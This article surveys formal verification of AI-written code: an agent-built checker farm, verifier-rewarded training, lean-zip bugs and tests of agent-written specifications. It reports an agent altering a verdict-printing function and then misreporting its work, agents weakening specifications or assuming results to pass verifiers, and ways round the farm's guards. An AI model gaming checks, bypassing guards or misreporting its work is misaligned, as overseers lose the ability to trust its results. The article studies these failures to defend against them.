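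Verus relies on Z3, so the fast checkers would still depend on the solver they were meant to check. To remove this dependence, the farm also certifies every answer that Z3 gives while Verus verifies the checkers. It validates the last step of Verus's translation from program to formula too, because a correct answer about the wrong formula would not show that the checkers are correct.

The specification for that validation failed four of its six reviews by other agents, although the validator had reported complete success in every round. In the fourth review, an agent constructed a symbol that two components read differently, and the farm reported a false query as both validated and certified. Philipp considers this the strongest evidence for his design, because the producing agents' own tests had passed, but it is also evidence that a faulty check can produce convincing results.

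### Errors in solvers and in other checkers

The farm certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 crates, which are packages of Rust code. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the checker for binary numbers accepted the other 16. Of the queries, 3,533 came from the code of the farm's own three checkers, and the rest came from 17 small examples that Philipp had written for a tutorial or that an agent wrote to explore Verus. Philipp says the result is not an estimate of coverage for other people's Verus code. Certifying and validating the queries took about 22 minutes on a laptop, compared with the roughly 23 minutes Verus had needed to verify the same code.

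The agents also built checkers for answer-set programming, in which a person describes a problem by rules and a solver looks for sets of facts, called answer sets, that fit them. Security researchers have used it to search for attacks on protocols. In that use, "no answer set" means that no attack exists within the limits of the search, and "optimal" can mean that no cheaper set of countermeasures would work. These claims are as hard to inspect as "unsatisfiable". Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs of the solver clingo, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

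Comparisons with the verified checkers and with independent solvers exposed soundness defects in three other proof checkers and five solvers. One of the checkers, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. Given a formula that requires x₈ to be true and x₁₀ to be false, with the second condition written as −010, it wrongly reports a contradiction. Z3 reported "unsatisfiable" for a problem about finite sets that has an obvious solution. The solver clasp, a component of clingo, reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed.

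Sundance, a new solver for program verification, made a different kind of error. Philipp tested it on a script that asserts x = 1, withdraws that assertion, and then asserts x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable", and produced a valid proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's LRAT checker accepts this proof because its only fault is that it addresses the wrong problem. His SMT checkers avoid the error by reading the original script themselves and checking that the certificate applies to it.

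These defects are the part of the work that outsiders have had a chance to test. Philipp reported most of them to the tools' maintainers on 18 November. He says that within three days the clasp team had fixed both of its reports and the Z3 team had closed its three, two with a fix. The drat-trim report had no answer. None of the SMT solver defects affects the queries that the farm certifies.

### Six leaks around the checkers

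The farm also had to withstand attacks. Philipp first told agents to deceive the farm's checks, but their safety guardrails blocked the attempt or stopped it partway. By then one agent had changed the function that prints a checker's verdict and stated in its final report that it had created nothing. The agent coordinating the farm then wrote a fixed list of attacks and ran each one against the real checks.

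The verified checker rejected all five false certificates in the catalogue, and the translation validator stopped all 39 attacks on the translation. The leaks were in the ordinary software and rules around them:

- The guard on frozen specifications blocked editing tools, but an agent could still change the files with shell commands.
- The scanner for forbidden shortcuts missed one in an included file, because it did not scan files of that type.
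- It missed another that ran over two lines.
- Tests that tested nothing, such as an empty test or a file compared with itself, all passed.
- No rule required the translation validator to run. It ran only because the agents had instructions to run it.
- The altered printing function passed every check. When someone set a certain variable, it printed "VERIFIED" for a proof that the checker had rejected.

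Philipp regards the last as the most serious. Verus had correctly verified the checker's decision, but it does not verify what the final function prints. The farm now freezes the files that contain such functions.

After the repairs, every attack in the catalogue failed, though as Philipp points out, the next variant might not. The guards also still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could use a language such as Python to rewrite both a protected file and the record that protects it. An agent need not be hostile to try something similar. When a guard blocked the coordinating agent from deleting a leftover branch of the project while tidying up, the agent tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it.

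### What users must still trust

Users of the farm no longer have to trust the solvers when answers are certified, and they no longer have to trust the agents' reports about their own work. They must still trust Isabelle's kernel and code generator, several compilers, and the front end and standard library of Verus. The manifest also lists the parsers that read input files, the code that prints verdicts, and the tools that had the six leaks.

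Nobody has read those parsers, which together with related drivers and output code come to about 8,500 lines. That is more than the specifications that a person reviewed, though the count includes some parts whose output the checkers verify. Philipp relies on second implementations and deliberately planted errors to find mistakes in the parsers. The parser for binary and floating-point numbers has no second implementation, and when a reviewer planted 18 errors in it, the agents' tests missed 15. Three of the missed errors could have let a false claim through, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

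The front end of Verus is a larger gap. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version he used that let it verify a false statement. In each case, Verus sends Z3 a query that is unsatisfiable, Z3 answers correctly, and the farm certifies the answer. He argues that his own checkers are safe because every certificate the farm accepts has also passed a checker that does not depend on Verus. People who used the farm on their own Verus programs would normally have no such independent version of their code, so a false statement about it could come with a valid certificate.

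Freezing a specification stops an agent from changing it but does not make it correct. Even the published standard for SMT solvers contained errors, including a definition that, taken literally, disagrees with Z3 on 12,867 inputs. A specification may also omit something important. Philipp's specification for LRAT requires only that a formula be unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts its certificate. A checker could meet this requirement and still secretly copy its input elsewhere or reject valid proofs in response to a hidden signal. Philipp did not build these backdoors, but he concludes that only a review of the specification could prevent them. The reviewing agents are a weak safeguard here because nearly all of them use the same model as the agents whose work they review, so they may miss the same errors.

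### Passing without a proof

Philipp's design assumes that an agent may try to obtain a passing verdict without doing the proof. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this, because it scores the model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the verdict, training reinforces any behaviour that produces a passing verdict.

An agent can get faulty code through verification by weakening the specification. The faulty refund function fails a contract that limits the total to 100. It passes if the agent deletes the limit, or adds a precondition that no request exceeds the amount left, which excludes every case the function handles badly. People also write weak specifications in good faith, but here the specification was adequate until the agent changed it.

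An agent can also leave the question unchanged and assume the answer. Program verifiers have statements that tell the solver to accept a fact without proof. If the agent uses one to assume that the limit holds, or to assume something false, from which anything can be proved, the verifier reports success. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a research system in which a model learned to cheat this way until its developers added filters.

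The harm may extend beyond bad proofs. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to exploit their rewards in coding tasks then misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models with a verifier's results as the reward and added an audit that can overrule the verifier. One part of the audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. It ignores changes to spacing and comments, but the program fails if a clause is missing, weaker or added. The other part searches for statements that make the verifier accept something without proof, and allows only those that the task's author put there.

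The team also replaced the all-or-nothing verdict with a graded score:

> s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V

Ω is a weighted fraction, from 0 to 1, of the facts that the verifier must prove for this task. The team fixes the list of facts in advance, so a model gains nothing by setting itself easy ones. A is 1 if the submission fails the specification check, P is 1 if it fails the proof check, and V is 1 if it verifies and passes both. Otherwise they are 0. The weights produce this order:

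| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, and passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified against an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

An honest attempt therefore always scores at least as well as a dishonest one. The paper states that submitting nothing scores higher than any dishonest attempt, but under its own weights, altering the specification scores higher than submitting nothing.

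In one logged episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. It required a whole number whose square lies strictly between two given bounds whenever the bounds differ by more than 2, but no such number exists for 4 and 8. The model worked this out, wrote in a comment that the method could not be correctly implemented, and inserted a false assumption to "acknowledge this limitation". Dafny reported success, but the audit gave the answer −3 instead of the top score it would otherwise have received. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check, but it ran out of space before submitting anything.

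The comment shows that the model was not hiding the assumption. Other failures look like accidents. In a second episode, the model submitted an almost empty program, which Dafny verified because it contained nothing to prove. After the audit rejected it, the model restored the original text and found a real proof. The audit examines only the submitted program, so it doesn't need to determine what the model intended. Ma and colleagues chose this approach because earlier research found that penalising suspicious reasoning teaches models to hide it.

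Their largest model has 35 billion parameters. On tasks it had not trained on, the share for which it wrote both a program and an accepted proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, which is based on real problems in Python projects. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the team reported the version of each model that did best on the same 124 and 109 test tasks.

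An otherwise identical run with an all-or-nothing reward reached 71.0% on DafnyBench. Both runs used the audit, so the comparison supports only the graded score. Better evidence for the audit is that 10% to 45% of submissions failed it at the start of training on DafnyBench, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, that share fell to nearly zero.

### What the audit cannot catch

Those failure rates come from the audit, so they show only that the model stopped cheating in ways the audit detects. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the proof check relies on a list of forbidden statements for each language and is only as good as that list. Philipp's scanner worked in a similar way and missed a forbidden statement because of a line break.

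A model could also find a program that exploits a bug in the verifier or its solver. Such a program would keep the original specification and contain no forbidden statements, so it would pass the audit. Certificates like Philipp's would expose a wrong answer from the solver, but not an error in the verifier's front end.

Neither check can detect flaws in the original specification. In the episode with the impossible task, the audit correctly rejected the model's assumption but could not report that the specification was at fault. Ma and colleagues leave people to judge the specification, and warn against treating it as a complete statement of what a program should do.

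Their last experiment shows that a model can prove a small program correct and still write a faulty patch for the real project. For each problem in a Python project, the model had to write a small program with a proof that captured the required behaviour, and a patch for the project itself. The verifier checked the small program, while the project's own tests, which the model could not see, checked the patch. In the final evaluation of the best run, the model produced a verified program for 95 of 109 problems, but its patch passed the tests for only 79. So for at least 16 problems, it had a valid proof of the required behaviour but a patch that failed the tests.

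## Bugs in a compression library proved correct in Lean

The models that Ma and colleagues trained proved facts about small programs written alongside the real ones. The main theorem for the compression library lean-zip is about the library's own code, but a bug hunt in April 2026 still found two bugs in the running program, which makes it a harder case for anyone who relies on proofs.

Lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a C library that many systems use to compress and decompress data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude write the code and the proofs with little human guidance. The work took about 660 Claude sessions between 19 February and 22 April, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026).

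### What the theorem covers

De Moura (2026) announced the work on 28 February in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, which describes four steps. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, its core compression method. It then ran the C library's existing tests on the new version, and all of them passed. Third, it stated and proved the theorems. The fourth step, writing a faster version and proving that it matches the readable one, was still under way.

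The main theorem, written out, reads:

> For every sequence of bytes d shorter than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level ℓ, decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) succeeds and returns d.

No test suite could establish this. The size limit comes from how Claude built the proof. Claude used "fuel", a counter that caps the number of steps a function can take so that Lean can verify that the function finishes, and it could show that the fuel was sufficient for data up to 1 GiB. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. CC quotes a similar theorem about raw DEFLATE in which the caller chooses the limit.

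The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. A decompressor often receives files made by other software, which may differ from lean-zip's output because DEFLATE allows many compressed forms of the same data. The theorem also doesn't require compressed data to be smaller than the original or to follow the zlib format, so two functions that each copied their input unchanged would satisfy it. The project has other theorems about parts such as Huffman coding and checksums, but the evidence that lean-zip behaves like the C library comes from the tests.

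Proving that a program follows the DEFLATE standard requires a formal version of the standard. Senjak (2018) had written one in Coq, now called Rocq. No proof could show that it matched the English text, so he tested it on a standard collection of files.

Users of lean-zip could also miss the proved code. In March, the README of kim-em's *lean-zip* (kim-em is Morrison's account) didn't mention the theorem. It described the package as bindings to zlib and a second compression library, and its examples called `Zlib.compress`, whereas the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`. Someone who copied the examples would therefore probably have run the old C code. t0yv0 (2026), a Mastodon user, made the broader point that the C library is the one deployed, and that a mathematically safer rewrite can still break systems that depend on performance the proof doesn't model.

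### Two bugs from one number

In the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes the bug hunt. The blogger removed the theorems, documentation and C bindings from a copy of lean-zip and gave the rest to a Claude agent. The blogger didn't tell the agent that the code came with proofs, fearing that it would give up early.

The agent built versions of the program that report memory errors as they happen, and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. It then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering six entry points to the library, such as extracting a ZIP archive or decompressing a gzip file. In 105,823,818 runs, it found four inputs that crashed the program.

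Both bugs start with the compressed size, in bytes, that a ZIP archive records for each file it contains. Lean-zip's archive reader passed this size to Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory and files for every compiled Lean program, without checking it against the archive's actual length.

A 156-byte archive can claim to contain several exabytes (several billion gigabytes). The runtime tries to reserve that much memory, fails, and stops the program. Anyone who can send the program a file can therefore crash it, which makes this a denial-of-service bug. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the claimed size before reserving memory.

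Now suppose the archive claims the largest number that fits in 64 bits, 2⁶⁴ − 1. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum wraps round, just as the refund total did with 32-bit integers:

> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23

The runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, then reads from the file as if it had room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. This causes a heap overflow, in which the program writes past the end of the memory it reserved. That can corrupt other data and sometimes lets an attacker take control. When kirancodes wrote the post, every version of Lean 4 had the faulty function and a fix was awaiting approval. That fix would not prevent the first crash. A size check in the archive reader would have stopped both files, but it would have left the runtime bug in place for other Lean programs.

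Neither bug contradicts the theorem. Both files trigger the bugs before decompression begins, in code that the theorem doesn't cover. No theorems had been proved about the archive reader, although kirancodes describes the stripped copy as consisting purely of verified code. The overflow is in the runtime, which is part of the trusted computing base. The runtime runs finished programs, while the kernel checks proofs, so the overflow gives no reason to think that the proof is invalid.

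### What "verified" led people to expect

On one reading, the episode shows that "verified" is a poor label, because people apply it to a whole package when the proof covers only particular functions in it. The blog post interprets the claim for lean-zip as a guarantee from Lean that the library has no implementation bugs, which is far more than the theorem establishes. De Moura's essay states the theorem accurately, but his slides for a talk on 8 May, titled *Lean*, still say that the AI "proved the code correct", about a month after the bug hunt. The slides print the theorem underneath, so anyone who reads Lean can find the exact claim. Most users of a compression library can't read Lean, and a crash harms them just as much whichever component caused it. CC's notes advise treating "proven" and "correct" as marketing words.

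Others read the episode as a success for the proved part. John Regehr, a computer scientist, had described the post as someone taking formally verified code and finding real problems. Weissenbacher (2026) replied that the problems were in the code without proofs, and quoted the post's summary that, apart from the runtime, the program had no memory errors in 105 million runs. Kirancodes agrees that this is the remarkable result.

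Weissenbacher is right about where the bugs were, but the 105 million fuzzing runs are weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear. The tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they would not have caught a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing. Lean also prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, with or without a theorem. The archive reader had no proofs, and its own code had no memory errors either. The agent itself credited Lean's type system for the lack of memory errors. The reason to believe that lean-zip restores what it compresses is still the proof.

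### How running code comes to have a proof

The runtime bug affected lean-zip because the compiled program runs on top of Lean's runtime. Morrison's project took the most direct approach by writing the program in Lean, the proof assistant's own language. De Moura favours this because it keeps the code and the proofs in one system, with no translation between them. To run the program, however, Lean's compiler translates it into C, and a C compiler turns that into machine code. The proof doesn't cover either compiler or the runtime. It also assumes unlimited memory, so it can't rule out the program running out of memory.

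Another approach starts with code that people use, or plan to use, in an ordinary programming language. A tool translates the code into the proof assistant, where someone proves theorems about the translation. For Rust, Charon and Aeneas together produce a Lean version. Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, used them in August 2026 on a Rust parser from its Linux kernel work. The company proved that on every input the parser returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever, but never does anything that Rust leaves undefined. It acknowledges that safe Rust already provides much of this. Lean FRO (2026) also lists Aeneas among the tools for verifying Signal's Rust code.

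With this approach, the program that runs is the original Rust, so it doesn't need Lean's runtime. Users must instead trust the Rust compiler, any library that the translation leaves out or only describes, and that the translation means the same as the original. Claude's conversion of zlib was also a translation, but its theorems apply only to the new Lean program. They would apply to the C library only if someone proved that it behaves like the Lean program.

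The remaining route is to reason about the machine instructions directly, as the seL4 team does for some processors. CC describes a project called evm-asm, which implements the virtual machine of the Ethereum blockchain in processor instructions, with Lean proofs about them. Adding two 256-bit numbers, for instance, takes 30 instructions. AI agents write most of the project, at 200 to 600 commits a day, and by May it had about 1.8 million lines and proofs for more than 50 of the virtual machine's operations. This approach removes the need to trust a compiler, but still requires trust in the hardware, the formal model of what each instruction does, and any code around the proved instructions. It would have exposed the heap overflow only if the proof had included the runtime's memory allocator. The prover would then have had to show that 24 + n never wraps round, and would have failed until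 someone restricted n.

### Random programs and a verified compiler

Researchers found bugs in software that came with correctness proofs well before AI systems wrote such proofs. CompCert, the verified C compiler, has a proof that its machine code behaves as the source program specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs when the compiled programs ran. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had miscompiled the program. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

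They found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the front end, which had no proof at the time. In one case, the compiled code evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large positive number. The main developer extended the proof in response to cover such conversions.

Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction stores a number in only 16 bits, but the model didn't include that limit, so CompCert generated instructions with numbers too large to fit. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary, rejected them, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program. The team also found a handful of crashes.

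All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it faster, but CompCert had none there. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no case where the version of CompCert then under development produced wrong code. Kirancodes cites the study as a precedent, with bugs in the unproved front end and none in the proved stages. The front-end bugs resemble the missing check in lean-zip's archive reader. But the PowerPC bugs are closer to the heap overflow, since in both cases the proof relied on a wrong description of the layer below, and adding proofs at the level above would not have helped.

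### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Six years later, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The developers of all three had proved that their servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The team read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

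| System | Code connecting it to network and disk | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first column covers what the study calls the shim layer, the thin, mostly unproved code between the proved program and the operating system. Verdi's shim deleted the old saved copy of its data before it finished writing the new one, so a crash in between could lose data. Chapar's shim relied on the network never dropping or duplicating a message, but used a network protocol that can do both. One of Verdi's eight bugs was a crash in code generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each missing entry in a log, and ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Neither Verdi's theorem nor lean-zip's included a limit on memory.

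The team searched for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs in the three prototypes. They also read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no protocol bugs in the prototypes is good evidence that the proofs helped.

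Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code where proved and unproved parts meet. A test kit the team aimed at those places could detect 13 of the 16. The same kind of testing would have helped lean-zip, because its archive reader is one of these places and the file that triggered the overflow in the runtime came in through it.

The bugs in the verification tools could have done more harm. IronFleet's build program read only the verifier's first message, which reported no errors even when the underlying solver had crashed. It missed a second message reporting the crash, so it accepted any program as verified, including one that asserted something false. The solver shipped with IronFleet did crash, because its package contained incompatible libraries.

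IronFleet's specification had a gap as well. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and applications usually expect the server to carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the check for duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but didn't regard it as a bug. They said they had known about it and that, as they understood the property they had proved, it didn't include handling each request exactly once.

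## Whether AI agents can write the right specification

Ma and colleagues gave their models a specification and left people to judge whether it was right. Kleppmann expects AI systems to help with this by translating ordinary language into formal specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 581 programming problems. The best of six models wrote specifications that passed every test for 78% of the problems.

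### The task and its hidden tests

The problems come from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. An agent receives a problem in English and a Verus file with two empty functions to fill in. The first is the precondition, which takes an input and checks whether the program has to handle it. The second is the postcondition, which takes an input and an output and checks whether the output is correct for that input. The agent does not have to write the program.

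The agent can edit files and run shell commands, and it has the Verus documentation, a worked example for another problem and detailed instructions written by Verus experts. It can also run a command that tests a draft specification on three sample cases and reports any errors. A correct specification accepts all three, so the agent gets no example of a case that the specification should reject. It has 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per problem.

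Hidden tests then judge the result. Writing a reference specification for every problem would have taken experts a long time, so Agarwal and colleagues used a feature of the contests instead. Codeforces lets contestants "hack" each other's programs by submitting an input meant to break one. The site decides whether the input is valid and, if so, whether the program's answer to it is correct. Its decisions yield four kinds of test:

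- a valid input, which the precondition should accept
- an invalid input, which the precondition should reject
- a correct answer, which the postcondition should accept
- a wrong answer, which the postcondition should reject

The site's official tests supply additional valid inputs and correct answers. A problem has about 230 tests on average, and a specification has to pass all of them.

Verus specifications are logical statements that normally can't be run on a particular case. The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If that fails, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust and runs it. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus so that it could compile more specifications, but they dropped the usual proof that the compiled version means the same as the original. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but users of the scores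 have to trust the compilation.

### Sorting, specified badly

Suppose a problem gives a number n of at least 1 and a list of n whole numbers, and asks for the list sorted from smallest to largest. A correct postcondition requires both that no value in the output is larger than the next and that every value occurs as often in the output as in the input.

Without the second part, the specification is so weak that Vojdani's function, which always returns an empty list, satisfies it. A wrong-answer test can reveal the mistake by checking whether the postcondition rejects an empty output for the input 3, 1, 2. An agent can easily repair the specification badly. If it adds that the output must be as long as the input, the postcondition still accepts 5, 5, 5 as an answer to 3, 1, 2. If it also adds that the same values must appear in both, the postcondition still accepts 1, 2, 2 as an answer to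 2, 1, 1.

Now suppose the agent includes both parts but requires each value to be smaller than the next. This specification is too strong because it rules out repeated values. A correct-answer test exposes the error, since the postcondition rejects 1, 2, 2 as an answer to 2, 1, 2. A correct sorting program fails verification because no output can satisfy the specification for a list with repeats. The developer loses time finding out why, but doesn't end up with a faulty program as a result of this error.

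A contradictory precondition does more damage. Say the agent mistypes a bound and requires n to be at least 1 and also less than 1. The verifier looks for an input that meets the precondition and makes the program violate the postcondition. No input meets the precondition, so there is nothing to find, and every program verifies, including one that returns the list unsorted. Such a specification is vacuous. The solver's "unsatisfiable" is correct here, and a certificate for it would be valid. Yet any valid-input test exposes the mistake at once, because the precondition rejects even 3, 1, 2. (An agent that adds a precondition to excuse its own faulty code is doing a milder version of the same thing on purpose.)

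The invalid-input tests catch the opposite error, a precondition that accepts inputs it should reject. For example, if the precondition does not require the list to have n values, a correct program that relies on that length may fail to verify.

Agarwal and colleagues say that a specification that accepts too much may let a faulty program through, while one that accepts too little may block a correct program. This is true of postconditions, but the reverse is true of preconditions. A precondition that accepts too little excludes some valid inputs, so the program still verifies even if it mishandles them.

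### What the models got wrong

The second column below counts specifications that passed every test. The third ignores the invalid inputs and wrong answers.

| Model | All tests | Valid inputs and correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
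| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

For nearly one problem in five, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should but also something it should not. Testing those specifications only on examples they should accept would not have revealed the error.

The three lowest-scoring models often failed because their specifications did not compile. The stronger models made subtler mistakes. One problem requires pairs of numbers whose only common divisor is 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex's specification checks only that the two numbers are not both even, so it accepts 3 and 6. Another requires four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area, but the same model's specification accepts rectangles with larger ratios. Both specifications are too weak, so a verifier would pass faulty programs against them.

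Gemini made the opposite mistake on a different problem. It wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 found a simpler one that worked. Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex both made a third kind of error when they left out the precondition that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a common point. Correct programs rely on that precondition, so nobody could prove them correct without it.

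The failures don't seem to come only from misunderstanding the problems. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary Python programs for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and 153 of the programs passed their tests. Writing a specification may well be harder than writing a program, because a specification has to separate the right answers from all the wrong ones, while a program only has to produce an answer. But the comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because 54 of the model's 245 failed specifications did not compile, which suggests trouble with Verus and not necessarily with the meaning of the problem.

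These scores may understate what current agents can do. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, is older than the Opus 5.5 that wrote most of Philipp's checkers. But contest problems are unusually easy to formalise, because they fit in one file and state the bounds on every number. Even so, Gemini's score fell from 90% on the easiest group of problems to 50% on one of the hardest. Ordinary requirements are much vaguer, and *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) lists ambiguity first among the obstacles to formalising them.

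### Specifications of programs that already run

When a program has no specification, an agent can write one from the code, and researchers can compare it with what the program does. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this task, built from eleven systems. It uses TLA+, the specification language that the model checker TLC reads. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) points out that a TLA+ specification can be well formed and still describe the wrong behaviour, for example because one of its conditions is too weak. SysMoBench therefore applies two harder tests after checking the syntax and checking that TLC can run the specification.

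One test compares the specification with traces of the real system. The researchers add logging to the system, run it, and cut the log into windows, each containing a state, an action and the next state. In a window from a lock, for example, the lock is free, thread 1 acquires it, and thread 1 then holds it. The specification passes if its version of the action leads from the first state to the second. The other test checks whether the specification satisfies invariants that experts wrote for the system, such as the rule that two threads never hold the lock at once.

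In 2025 the models did well on a spinlock, a simple lock that waiting threads keep trying to acquire, but badly on Etcd Raft, which keeps copies of data on several servers in agreement. With a plain prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4's Raft specification reached the trace test, where it handled 7.7% of the logged actions correctly. In an article for SIGOPS, a group of operating-systems researchers, the benchmark's developers report that the leading models of 2026 average about 46% on traces and 41% on invariants, with near-perfect syntax.

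A common fault was describing the textbook protocol instead of the program. In ZooKeeper, another of the systems, servers vote to elect a leader. When a server receives a new vote from a peer, it overwrites that peer's old vote. Claude's specification kept both votes, as many textbook models do, so it could count votes that the real system had discarded.

These averages are for models that write a specification directly from a prompt. Specula, an agent built to write specifications, scored 15% on the Etcd traces with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and now gets full marks on every current task. That is fast progress, but Specula's developers also built the benchmark. A blog review, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), notes that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election, so success on them may not carry over to other software.

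*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) shows why the trace test is needed. Four Claude models each wrote a specification of the spinlock, and all four specifications passed the syntax check, ran successfully and satisfied all three invariants. On 28 trace windows from the real operating system, they scored 89%, 50%, 50% and 21%. Haiku 4.5's specification, which scored lowest, never left its initial state. It satisfied the rule that only one thread may hold the lock because no thread could ever take it, so it was as vacuous as the contradictory precondition for sorting. Its 21% came entirely from six windows in which the correct result is no change.

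A specification can fail a window even when the model understood the system. One that scored 50% released the lock correctly when run from the start, but its release rule also depended on an internal variable that the replay did not set. Dubray then asked for specifications written as a plain function from a state and an action to the next state. All 40 specifications in this form passed every phase on the spinlock and a second small system. None of the 20 for Etcd Raft did, although a handwritten specification in the same form passed all 97 windows.

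### Full marks for copying a mistake

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) tested seven models from two companies on software that takes card payments in Dubray's own restaurant. The models wrote specifications of the software from its source code. When asked for a plain function, each model averaged between 88% and 100% on 101 windows, and Claude Fable 5 scored 100% in every attempt.

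Those 101 windows include runs in which the software recorded a payment of $16.80 on an order of $21.80 and marked the order paid. A specification could get full marks only by reproducing that mistake. Agreement with traces is evidence of what a program does, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a model of a system may not capture the system's design requirements. To find the fault, Dubray needed a separate statement of what should happen, such as that the software never records a payment smaller than the order. TLC found several sequences of events that violate properties like this one, and the whole audit found seven gaps in how the software handles failures.

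The traces also came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. When a shop sends the same payment request twice, the company replies with an error message that identifies the first payment. The restaurant's code looked for the payment's number in the field where the emulator put it. The company's real test service puts the number in a different place, so an entire recovery procedure in the code could never run. Because the emulator contained the same mistake as the code, no number of emulated traces would have exposed it, but a single experiment on the test service did.

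One requirement was in neither the code nor the traces. A draft repair refunded partial payments automatically. The owner objected that the till has no separate refund permission for each employee, so any employee could have triggered a refund. Dubray concedes that the formal method could not have discovered this requirement.

### Why nobody can prove fidelity

Agarwal and colleagues define a faithful specification with two sets. Let R_I contain every pair of an input and an output that the English description allows, and let R_F contain every pair that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful if

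> R_F = R_I

A machine can prove that two sets are equal only if both have formal definitions. R_F has one, but R_I is given only by the English text and whatever its author had in mind. Someone could write a formal definition of R_I and prove that R_F matches it, but that definition would be another specification, and someone would still have to check whether it fits the English. Senjak faced this problem with the DEFLATE standard and used testing instead.

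The English description may not fully determine R_I. "Sort the customers by name" leaves open how to order two customers with the same name. "Never refund more than the price" leaves open whether the price includes delivery. Whoever writes the formal specification has to choose, and often nobody has thought about the choice until then.

However, a single input-output pair can prove a specification wrong, if the specification accepts the pair and its author would reject it, or the reverse. Each of the usual remedies is a way of searching for such a pair.

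### Looking for a mismatch

Examples are the simplest way to check a specification. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a few dozen tests of each kind would have caught most of the faulty specifications they found, and that adding more tests from the same sources would have caught few others. This is encouraging for anyone who has to write examples by hand. But many of their tests came from contestants trying to break programs, and these exposed failures that the official tests missed. Tests from a new source might likewise expose failures that all of these missed. The drop in GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 77% to 58% is a good reason to include examples that the specification should reject, such as two refunds of 60 on an order of 100 at the shop.

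A person can also check a specification by naming a property that should follow from it and having a machine try to prove that it does. For example, a correct specification of sorting implies that the first value of the output is the smallest value in the input. A specification that says only "the output is in order" does not imply this, so the proof fails and shows that the specification is too weak. Unlike an example, such a property covers every input.

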